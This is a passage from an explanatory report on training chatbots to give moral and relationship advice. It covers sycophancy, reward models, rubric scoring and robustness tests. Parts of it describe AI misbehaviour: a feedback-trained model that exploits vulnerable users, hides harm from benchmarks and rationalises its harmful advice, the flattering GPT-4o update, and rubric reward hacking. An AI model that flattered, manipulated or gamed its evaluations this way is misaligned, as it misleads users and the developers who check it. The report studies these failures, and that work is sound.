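Two common remedies worked less well than the researchers had hoped. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but made the model look safer on benchmarks. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change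 after training. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model's scores on these tests matched the original model's.

The researchers also let the therapy model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

No real people took part. The models are now old, though the researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They concede that one of the four set-ups was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. Their argument requires only that a small minority of users reward bad advice, which is plausible given the evidence that people rate affirming answers more highly. Paid raters are somewhat safer. The model usually knows nothing about who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share on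 average.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after that study, OpenAI had trouble with feedback from real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

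For example, suppose the combined reward for an honest answer to the man who missed the wedding is 0.30 higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.12 towards flattery. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.18 ahead, so testing each change separately would not reveal a problem. Any two leave it 0.06 ahead, but with all three the flattering answer is 0.06 ahead, and training pushes the model towards it.

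The tests before release didn't stop the update either. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and no evaluation used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

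By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then said that it would:

- treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the test numbers look good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process
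- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help when users come to regret advice they liked, but it still leaves out people like the man's friend.

Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and neither gives test scores or shows what would have happened without the new signal, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

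### Clinicians' ratings and personal guidance

Later that year, OpenAI followed a more deliberate cycle for conversations about mental health. It released the resulting update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the five steps: define the problem, measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, train the model and change the product, then measure again and repeat where needed. OpenAI wrote the definitions as detailed guides to good and bad answers, and used them to teach the model and track its behaviour.

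More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal answers, and others analysed or rated answers from different models. OpenAI doesn't state whether the ratings entered training as preferences, so the firmest evidence is about how clinicians judged the result. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations:

| Kind of conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Compliance in automated tests, earlier GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 |
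|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because they use different starting models and perhaps different conversations, but the contrast is still a useful warning. Clinicians found 58 undesired answers on emotional reliance for every 100 that GPT-4o gave, even though an automated score of 97% suggests that almost nothing is left to fix. If a guide overlooks a fault, the training and the automated test can both miss it, but clinicians can notice it.

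These conversations are about crises. Anthropic's 2026 work on personal guidance is closer to questions of who wronged whom. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. The sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

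Anthropic turned these findings into training data. Its researchers identified how users push back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They then created fictional relationship scenarios based on those patterns, and another copy of Claude graded the answers. To test the new models, they took real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and had each new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

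Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and it also fell for other kinds of guidance. Anthropic doesn't claim the new data caused the drop, because many other things changed between the two models. Claude models also did the grading, and people checked a small part of it, so a blind spot shared by the models could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic also used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons differently from OpenAI. Users who pressed them shared their conversations, which the researchers searched for failures to test against. A wrong rating does much less damage when it is used to find bad conversations than when it is used as a reward.

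### Stopping rules

The developer should write the stopping rule before the first round, so that promising results can't influence it. The main measure should be how often independent raters prefer the new model's answers on the fixed questions. The developer should also track the share of at-fault users the model clears, the share of blameless users it faults, the share of answers without a clear stance, and the flipped-pair results. Warmth should be scored separately. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025) that the company can train and test warmth and sycophancy independently, and separate scores would show whether that holds for a given model.

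Small changes in these measures can be due to chance. If raters make 400 comparisons per round, an approval rate near 74% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the drop from 74% to 73% in the invented table is too small to distinguish from chance. The drop to 65% is probably real. A workable rule would be to stop after two rounds in a row without a gain larger than the margin, and keep the model with the highest approval. Under this rule, the developer in the table would stop after round 4 and keep the model from round 2. Part of that model's lead may be luck, so the developer should report its result on the unopened test questions.

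In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the version with the highest reward had learned to exploit its users. They tested that version because they expected developers to choose it, which is tempting because the reward takes no extra work to obtain.

No fixed number of rounds is right for every model. PALMS used one revision, PlurPO used three rounds, and gains levelled off after three in the 2025 simulations. Three is a reasonable number to budget for. Some patterns, though, call for a change well before then:

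| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while raters' approval stalls | The model is exploiting the reward model's errors | Return to the best earlier version, or retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons |
| The model clears fewer at-fault users but faults more blameless ones | It has learned to criticise, not to tell cases apart | Add matched cases in which the user did nothing wrong |
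| Fewer answers endorse the user, and more avoid a verdict | Vague answers are winning comparisons | Tell raters when an answer must take a stance |
| Averages hold steady while answers to one group get worse | The feedback rewards bad advice to that group | Stop using that feedback and read the conversations it rated highly |
| Careful raters keep splitting on the same kind of case | The written norm doesn't settle it | Revise the norm |

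In the last row, collecting more data is a mistake. If raters split because they are tired or the guide is confusing, better instructions or more votes will help. If they have read the same guide carefully and still disagree about whether two days' notice insulted the bride or was the best the man could do, more votes will only give a more precise estimate of the split. Kirk and colleagues criticise the field for assuming that people's values are stable and universal, and a developer who treats every split as noise makes that assumption.

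Experts also disagree about whether an answer is desirable. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A model or judge that matches an individual clinician about that often already agrees with the clinicians as much as they agree with each other. Training it further to match individual labels would mostly teach it one clinician's opinions.

Sometimes the developer decides that the model has been trained to give the wrong kind of answer. In August 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT should respond when somebody asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" Gizchina's *ChatGPT Told Users to Break Up With Their Partners* reports that the company wanted the chatbot to help people think the question through rather than answer it for them. After such a change, even recent comparisons work against the new norm if they rewarded a clear yes or no.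 The developer has to rewrite the guide, set aside or re-rate the affected pairs, correct the test targets and measure the current model again before starting another round.

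## Training the reasons as well as the verdict

Most of the training described so far rewards an answer for its verdict or its stance. A developer could also reward the reasons, hoping that learning to argue better will improve the model's judgment.

Suppose a man promised to drive his elderly neighbour to a hospital appointment, then cancelled the night before because a friend offered him a football ticket. The neighbour took a taxi and arrived on time. He asks a chatbot whether he wronged her, and says he feels terrible. The chatbot answers that he did wrong her, and explains why.

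### What makes a reason good

A reason can support the verdict, persuade the reader, or be what caused the model's answer. Suppose a man writes that he feels terrible about breaking a promise to take his neighbour somewhere, and the model says he was wrong. "She was relying on you, and you left her one evening to find another way there" supports that verdict because it cites a fact that counts against him. "A community is only as strong as the promises its members keep" might persuade more readers, but it would apply to any broken promise. The model may have faulted him only because he wrote that he felt terrible, and added the reason about his neighbour afterwards.

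| A good reason | How to test it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the verdict | Change the fact it cites and ask whether the verdict should change | It is true but has no bearing on the case |
| Persuades | Ask readers whether it convinces them | Readers respond to the style |
| Caused the answer | Replace it and see whether the model's verdict changes | The model settled on the verdict for some other reason |

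Models can reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the principles behind people's and models' ethical judgements. Models often treated everyday wrongdoing as a breach of politeness or personal boundaries, while people more often cited trust, truthfulness or promise-keeping. The difference would matter to the man, because a kinder message would have fixed rudeness but not a broken promise.

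The models were also poor at recognising when something is irrelevant to a case. On questions about duty, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% for the leading models and 55.8% for open ones).

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that training teaches models to sound morally mature. They had an AI judge sort more than 600 answers from 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The judge placed 86% of the models' answers in the two highest stages, compared with about 20% for people. The answers hardly varied across six quite different dilemmas. Some models also paired lofty principles with choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage.

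The lofty tone is well documented here, but the mismatch between principles and choices is harder to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons and people can make the same choice for reasons at any stage. The evidence that training is responsible is also mixed, since the type of training had no statistically significant effect on the stage. But Kasat and colleagues think other kinds of training could help, and cite MoralReason, which applies reinforcement learning to structured moral reasoning.

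Finding out what caused an answer takes an experiment. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) describes one on fact-checking, using a model that can fill in blanks in a text in any order. The researchers fixed a wrong verdict and had the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the fixed verdict and supported the right one. In most of the others, it supported the wrong verdict with faulty logic (37%) or invented facts (13%).

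They then did the reverse, fixing the justification and letting the model fill in the verdict. Its verdicts were right 57.3% of the time with the corrupted justifications from the previous test, and 97.1% of the time with good justifications written for the dataset. So the reasons did affect the verdict, and the same model could also make up reasons for a verdict it hadn't chosen. Factual claims can be checked against evidence, so the effect on moral questions could be quite different. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that explicit deliberation made models' moral verdicts only slightly more stable.

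### Scoring reasons against an expert's list

A developer has to score a model's reasons before rewarding them. The largest attempt is *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios with 23,018 criteria for good reasoning. In 58.6% of the scenarios the model advises a person, such as someone whose friend has cooked an unappetising meal, and in the rest it has to act on its own. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote at least 20 criteria per scenario, and a second expert reviewed each list.

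Each criterion carries a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Roughly speaking, the score is the weighted share of criteria that the reasoning satisfies, and avoiding a fault counts as satisfying a criterion. A short, invented list for the man and his neighbour might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that she relied on his promise | +3 | Yes |
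| Weighs the short notice against how easily she found a taxi | +2 | No |
| Suggests a way to make it up to her | +1 | Yes |
| Advises him to invent an excuse | −3 | Yes, by avoiding it |

The answer earns 7 of 9 points, or 78%. No criterion covers whether he was in the wrong, so an answer that cleared him could earn the same score. This is deliberate, because *MoReBench* covers dilemmas in which more than one conclusion is defensible. To check that the lists of criteria were neutral, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 scenarios. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even experts trying to reason well in about 500 words earned only around half of the maximum.

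An AI judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b, decided whether each criterion was met. The benchmark scores mainly the thinking that a model writes before its answer. Across 14 models from 2025, the results table gives these average shares of criteria satisfied (the paper's own discussion quotes somewhat lower averages for some of them):

| What the criteria cover | Satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
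| Clear reasoning | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping the person find a way forward | 50.1% |
| Weighing the considerations against one another | 47.9% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how one consideration outweighs another. When asked to reason within a particular ethical theory, they scored highest with Kantian ethics (65.9%) and utilitarianism (64.8%), and lower with virtue ethics (58.0%) and a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people (56.7%).

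These scores correlated only weakly with tests of mathematics, coding, general expert knowledge and user preference, with correlations from −0.245 to 0.216. With only 14 models, a correlation below about 0.53 can't be distinguished from chance, so a moderate link could still exist. But developers shouldn't assume that a model that is good at mathematics, or popular with users, also reasons well about ethics.

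In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest, perhaps because it wrote out more steps and so met more criteria. Correcting the score for length partly reversed this. The score for a model's thinking was also a poor predictor of the score for the answer users read. The correlation was 0.47 with the length correction and 0.21 without it, and neither was statistically significant.

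Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark underrates models. An ordinary answer doesn't mention every consideration, so they had models list the criteria, as the experts had. On 100 scenarios, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. They also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's own rule on how general a criterion should be. Rewriting the lists to follow the rule raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

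This is good evidence that some of the low scores came from the benchmark, but weaker evidence that the models reason well, because the list-writing task barely separates strong models from weak ones. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the experts' criteria, yet its ordinary answers scored 54%. Listing relevant considerations seems easier than organising them into a reasonable answer. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish the two skills, and think better training after pretraining would improve the second.

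A checklist also becomes less reliable once it serves as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to satisfy the listed criteria while their answers became wordier, less relevant and less accurate. On medical questions, judges who compared answers without the list rated the trained model 2.26 points below the original on a seven-point scale. When a stronger judge applied the list during training, the drop was still 0.95 points, because the judge applied the list correctly but the list was incomplete. In the neighbour's case, the equivalent would be an answer that mentions her age, her health, the taxi fare, the football ticket and the value of friendship but never explains which of them decides the matter.

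### Learning from written explanations

A simpler approach is to train the model to imitate good reasons. In *Beyond Labels*, Kabir, Sultan and colleagues (2024) took 5,000 statements from the ETHICS benchmark, each labelled ethical or unethical, and had 12 people write a reason for each label. They used SFT, with no preference pairs, on two 7-billion-parameter models that are now long out of date. They trained each model once on the labels alone and once on the labels with the reasons. Five people then judged each reason the models gave as good or bad, by majority vote.

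| On 500 held-out statements | Untrained | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, correct labels | 45.4% | 47.4% | 82.2% |
| Mistral 7B, bad reasons | 35.4% | 18.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, correct labels | 36.4% | 62.8% | 89.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, bad reasons | 52.0% | 38.4% | 9.4% |

Adding reasons likely improves the verdicts by less than the measured 27 or 35 points, because something probably went wrong when the larger models trained on labels alone. About 58% of the statements in the full collection are ethical, so a model that called everything ethical would probably have beaten Mistral's 47.4%. BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 78.6% after training on labels alone.

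The version trained with reasons was again the most accurate on a collection of hateful and harmless comments that neither model had trained on. It beat the version trained on labels alone by 25 points for Llama but only 3 for Mistral.

The human evaluators judged whether a reason resembled good human reasoning, which isn't quite the same as whether it supports the label. In one example, Llama's reason for faulting somebody who claims a right to eat in a swimming pool is that pools are for swimming and people who want to eat should go to the kitchen. A person might write that, but it may show only that eating in the pool is against the rules, not that it is unethical.

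In the examples that Kabir and colleagues print, the label also comes before the reason. A language model generates text in order, so a reason that follows the label can't have influenced it in that answer. Training on reasons may still have changed how the model processes a statement.

### Diagnosing the fault first

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, reverse that order. Their models receive a message and a morally faulty reply, and have to work out what is wrong with the reply before they rewrite it. For faults that are implied and not stated outright, the model goes through five steps:

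1. Identify the actions that the reply mentions or implies.
2. Work out their consequences.
3. Use these to identify the moral values at stake, such as care, fairness or loyalty.
4. Judge whether the reply respects those values, and explain why.
5. If it doesn't, change the actions responsible and write a better reply.

For openly abusive language, a shorter version finds the offensive words and removes them. To create the training examples, the researchers gave an existing language model the known answers and asked it to explain them. They then finetuned three small models on the results. No person rated answers for the training. According to the project page *Moral Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the finetuned model receives only the message and the reply at test time and has to produce the diagnosis itself.

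On harmful replies that users had tricked a chatbot into giving, a combination of the long and short versions produced the best corrections. The researchers compared it with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with training on the same data without any reasoning:

| Replies successfully corrected | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 60.5% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
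| Trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 70.2% | 76.6% |
| Trained to diagnose first | 90.0% | 90.5% | 94.4% |

The smallest model gained nearly 30 points over training without reasoning, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama gained only about 2. For both larger models, ordinary step-by-step reasoning did worse than no reasoning, so the content of the reasoning mattered more than whether there was any.

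Chen and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis influenced the correction. When they replaced the harmful actions named in the diagnosis with random ones, the rewritten reply's similarity to the original harmful content rose from 0.660 to 0.715, where 1 means identical in meaning. The model had therefore used the diagnosis at least partly. Replacing the values the model had identified with the correct ones also raised its score for moral judgement from 0.656 to 0.676. Both effects are small, but few studies of moral explanations test for causation.

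The method's tests covered abuse, stereotypes and harmful instructions, where the right correction is usually clear. Advice is harder because the diagnosis can identify what the verdict depends on without settling how much each consideration matters. A model could follow the same steps with the man who cancelled, noting that he broke a promise at short notice and that his neighbour had to find a taxi. People could accept both points and still disagree about how much the cancellation wronged her, since she got to her appointment on time.

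### Rewarding the better argument

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), at Google DeepMind, ran the most direct test of whether better arguments bring better verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, they trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding it for arguing well, using the model's own comparisons of the arguments.

The researchers took their dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model found 185 candidates, such as whether a man may steal bread for his sister's starving child, and translated each into logical statements. A program then kept only the dilemmas in which either of two duties could be met alone, but not both, which ruled out an easy compromise. The researchers paired each of the remaining 156 with five ethical approaches (Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social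 contract theory) to make 780 prompts.

For each prompt, training worked like this:

1. The model writes eight arguments from the assigned ethical approach.
2. The same model compares all 28 possible pairs in both orders, which takes 56 judgements. It considers 15 qualities, including whether the premises support the conclusion, whether the tone suits the issue, and whether the argument answers likely objections. Its overall preference supplies the reward.
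3. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie. The Rao-Kupper model then converts the wins, losses and ties into a strength for each argument.
4. A penalty lowers the reward of arguments that are long compared with the other seven.
5. Training makes an argument more likely if its reward is above the average of the other seven, and less likely if it is below. If an argument earns 1.2 and the others average 0.4, its advantage is 0.8.

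In step 5, the updates applied only to the visible answer, not to the thinking that the model wrote beforehand. This was done to give the model less incentive to make its thinking look good to the judge.

To check the judge, the researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had already rated. It chose the same argument regardless of order for 66.5% of the pairs, and on those pairs its choice matched the human ratings 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 55.0% where people rated the two arguments about equally and 93.3% where they clearly preferred one. A judge seven times larger matched the human ratings only slightly more often, at 80.4%, but chose consistently on far more pairs.

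That is a respectable result for such a small model. But the check used arguments written by people, not the ones the model wrote in training. It also tested whether the judge could recognise a well-made argument, and a well-made argument can support a bad conclusion.

### Firmer verdicts, but no better ones

The researchers then tested the model on questions unlike the novels. The table also includes the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to demonstrate the desired behaviour. Lower numbers are better in every row except the last.

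| Measure | Untrained | Trained on arguments | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Hedges instead of giving clear advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
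| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable run | No comparable run |

Training made the model more decisive. It hedged about a quarter as often, and swapping the order of the options changed its verdict less than half as often. But it was as likely as before to side with whoever told the story, slightly more likely to accept the story as told, and slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable. A developer who measured only hedging and the effect of option order would have concluded that the model's moral judgement had improved.

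The framing result should be read with caution because the models graded their own answers for framing acceptance and hedging. A larger Gemma judge put framing acceptance at 54.3% before training and 58.6% afterwards. The two judges clearly applied very different thresholds, but both recorded an increase. Siding with the narrator, order effects and fable accuracy were measured without a judge, so the main finding doesn't depend on this disagreement.

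Of all the features the researchers tracked, the words "must" and "should" were most strongly linked with high rewards. The model's use of them rose by 24% to 49%, depending on the ethical approach, between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, partly because its answers grew longer. "Because" and "although" became less common, and "thus" became more common overall. In an early answer to a dilemma about execution, the model explained that a person has unconditional worth because they can reason about morality. In a later answer, it announced that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

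So the judge tended to reward arguments that sounded like rulings, and the model learned to write them under all five approaches, which suggests that its style changed more than its moral outlook. The model also used "can", "may" and "might" more often under every approach except the Kantian one, so it didn't become more dogmatic in every respect. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict adopts the user's own account because it is the easiest premise available. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results from the worked examples, where the most decisive answers also accepted the user's framing much more often.

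On the first three measures, including siding with the narrator, the four chosen examples did better than training and required almost no resources. But they also made the model more likely to accept the user's framing, and it called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 before training and 3 after. The random examples were worse on both counts, with the model calling 103 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable. A prompt that fixes one fault can easily introduce another, and a developer would need all of these measures to notice the new one.

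Two variations on the training produced similar results. One used invented dilemmas instead of novels, and the other also trained the model's thinking. Both kept most of the improvement on reordered options and sided with the narrator somewhat more often than the main version.

Part of the explanation may be that the reward could not favour a sound verdict. The program had checked only that the duties conflicted, not which one mattered more, and the judge had no correct verdict to compare with, so an argument for the worse choice could win just by being better made.

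The study used no human feedback in training, and it trained only one small model, once for each version. Its result is a strong reason to be wary of letting a model grade its own arguments, but it doesn't show what would happen if people rated the reasons. Careful human raters might notice that an argument ignores the neighbour or takes the man's account for granted, but they might also prefer the firmer argument, as the model did.

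### Keeping the two scores apart

A developer who rewards reasons should therefore score them separately from the verdict. Suppose one answer tells the man, "You were wrong. She was counting on you," and another clears him with an elegant argument about spontaneity and the limits of obligation. The first answer's verdict is right by the developer's norm, so it scores 1 for its verdict and 0.4 for its reasons. The second scores 0 for its verdict and 0.9 for its reasons. If reasons count twice as much as the verdict, both answers average 0.6, and the model gets no more reward for the right one. If only the reasons count, the wrong answer gets more than twice the reward of the right one.

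One remedy is for raters to compare reasons only among answers whose verdict the written norm allows. An answer with a disallowed verdict then loses however well it is written, and raters judge the rest on how well they explain their verdict. Where the norm allows either verdict, raters choose between the answers by their reasons.

The training pairs should also include fluent arguments for the wrong verdict, marked as rejected. Developers can produce these by asking a model to make the best case for clearing the man. Other pairs should match an eloquent right answer with a plain wrong one, or the model may learn to treat good writing as a sign of a wrong answer. Developers can also use these pairs to test an AI judge before training starts. If the judge picks the eloquent wrong answer in 40 of 100 pairs, its preferences will teach the model to argue well for whatever conclusion the model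 reaches.

To check whether the reasons support the verdict, the developer can hide the verdict and ask raters to guess it from the reasons alone. Suppose an answer faults a man for backing out of a promise to his neighbour. Raters will probably guess that verdict if they read that the neighbour was relying on him and had only one evening to make other plans. If they read only that promises and friendships both matter, they will have to guess at random.

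## Testing whether the gains carry over to new questions

Suppose a man borrows his cousin's car, scrapes the door in a car park and returns it without mentioning the damage. Before preference training, a model tells him that small scratches happen. After training, it tells him that he should have told his cousin. If the training data included many stories about borrowed things, the new answer may show only that the model learned to handle questions about borrowed things. The developer also needs to test how the model responds when the man tells the story differently, wants help writing a text message instead of a verdict, or argues back.

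The tests below are roughly in order of difficulty, starting with the questions closest to the training data:

| Test | The man and the car | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen questions from the same source | He posts on the forum that supplied the training data | The model hasn't just memorised cases | Whether it relies on that forum's style and usual conflicts |
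| The same case reworded or retold | A friend describes what he did | The verdict doesn't depend on the wording or the narrator | Whether the verdict is right |
| A different kind of question | He wants a text message that blames somebody else | The norm affects answers even when nobody asks for a verdict | How the model handles other kinds of request |
| Another language | He asks in Portuguese | The change isn't tied to English | Whether the norm suits Portuguese speakers |
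| A long conversation | He insists for ten messages that the scratch is trivial | The model can withstand pressure | Whether it would change its mind for a good reason |
| Effects on people | He decides whether to tell his cousin | The advice changes what people do | Whether the cousin is better off, unless somebody asks him |

A model can pass a harder test and fail an easier one, so no single test can stand in for the rest.

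### Unseen questions from the same source

Most training studies don't test beyond this level. PlurPO, for example, trained a separate model for each dataset, so its results don't show whether training on AITA posts improves general advice.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tested whether a model can learn an ethical theory and apply it to scenarios it hasn't seen. They took 680 scenarios from an older dataset in which human annotators had disagreed about which of two actions was better. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and chose an action each time. An and Du used these choices as the correct answers, so the answers record how Claude interprets each theory.

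The researchers started from Qwen3-4B, a small model that had only been through pretraining, and used some supervised fine-tuning to teach it to write out its reasoning. They then trained one copy per theory with reinforcement learning. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the action that fitted the theory, lost 1 point for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to a limit of 2. With seven of these words, an answer scored 5 if it chose the right action and 1 if it chose the wrong one. The right action with none of the words scored 3, so vocabulary couldn't make up for a wrong choice, but the scoring still rewarded the model for sounding utilitarian whether or not it reasoned that way.

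For this stage, An and Du used only scenarios on which the theories disagreed. They trained on 119 of these and tested on another 50:

| Alignment score on the test scenarios | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Best utilitarian version | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Best deontological version | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

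The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450. These are large gains, but they aren't percentage points of accuracy. The researchers first calculated how often the model's choices fitted each theory, and then converted the three results into scores that add up to 1:

score for theory *f* = exp(s_f / τ) / (sum of exp(s / τ) over all three theories)

Here s_f is the share of choices that fit theory *f*, and τ sets how much the formula exaggerates differences. Suppose a model's choices fit utilitarianism 80% of the time and each of the other theories 50% of the time. With τ at 0.1, the formula turns this 30-percentage-point lead into a score of 0.91 for utilitarianism and about 0.05 for each of the others.

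The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined, which An and Du attribute to possible overfitting or instability. Training on virtue ethics only lowered the virtue score. They suggest the model already leaned toward virtue ethics, though its starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve. They also picked the best version of each model by its score on the test scenarios, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new scenarios.

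The test scenarios came from the same collection as the training scenarios, had the same two-option format and got their labels from the same model. They are therefore better described as held-out data, though An and Du call the test out-of-distribution.

Following an assigned theory is also a much narrower skill than giving good advice. An adviser has to work out which considerations matter in a case, how much each one counts and what the person hasn't mentioned. In this experiment, the researchers chose the theory in advance, and the scenario supplied the facts and the options. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight but will soon be able to again. The answer labeled utilitarian is to kill him, so a model with a perfect utilitarian score would recommend it, even though the laws of war forbid it.

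### The same case in different words

The model should reach the same verdict about the scratched car whether the man or his friend describes it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this kind of stability on their AITA posts. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit each post in 11 ways and collected about 129,000 verdicts on the edited versions from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Two people checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. In a separate test, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the posts.

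| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor details | A different time of day | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | A third-person account of "the main person" | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | In the system message, which is separate from the user's text | 22.5% |
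| No instructions | Only the post | 55.0% |

Some of the changes in verdict are due to chance. When the models judged the same unedited post three times, their verdicts varied for 8.3% of posts on average. Minor edits therefore had no clear effect, but changing the point of view did. Of the verdict changes that edits caused, 58% altered whether the narrator was judged to be at fault at all.

The persuasive cues didn't always help the narrator. In one post, a man asks if he was wrong to question his girlfriend for drinking caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of them faulted him. Across all posts, adding such a line made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. A developer who tests only for flattery would miss this kind of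 error.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that changing the instructions matters more than anything else they tried. The comparison is a little unfair, because they tested the instructions on a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. Half of that sample was therefore "everyone at fault" or "no one at fault", the least stable verdicts. In the full set of posts, over half of the verdicts put all the blame on the other party, and those rarely change.

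Removing the instructions still had a large effect. The share of answers that put the blame on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of answers gave no verdict. Nobody supplies a list of labels in ordinary use, so a model may fault the man with the car far less often there than it did in a developer's test.

### Irrelevant stories

Messages to chatbots often contain details that are irrelevant to the question. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) drew on some psychology experiments suggesting that people help others more when they smell cinnamon rolls and less when a lawnmower is running. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant, and put one before each moral question. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul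 smell.

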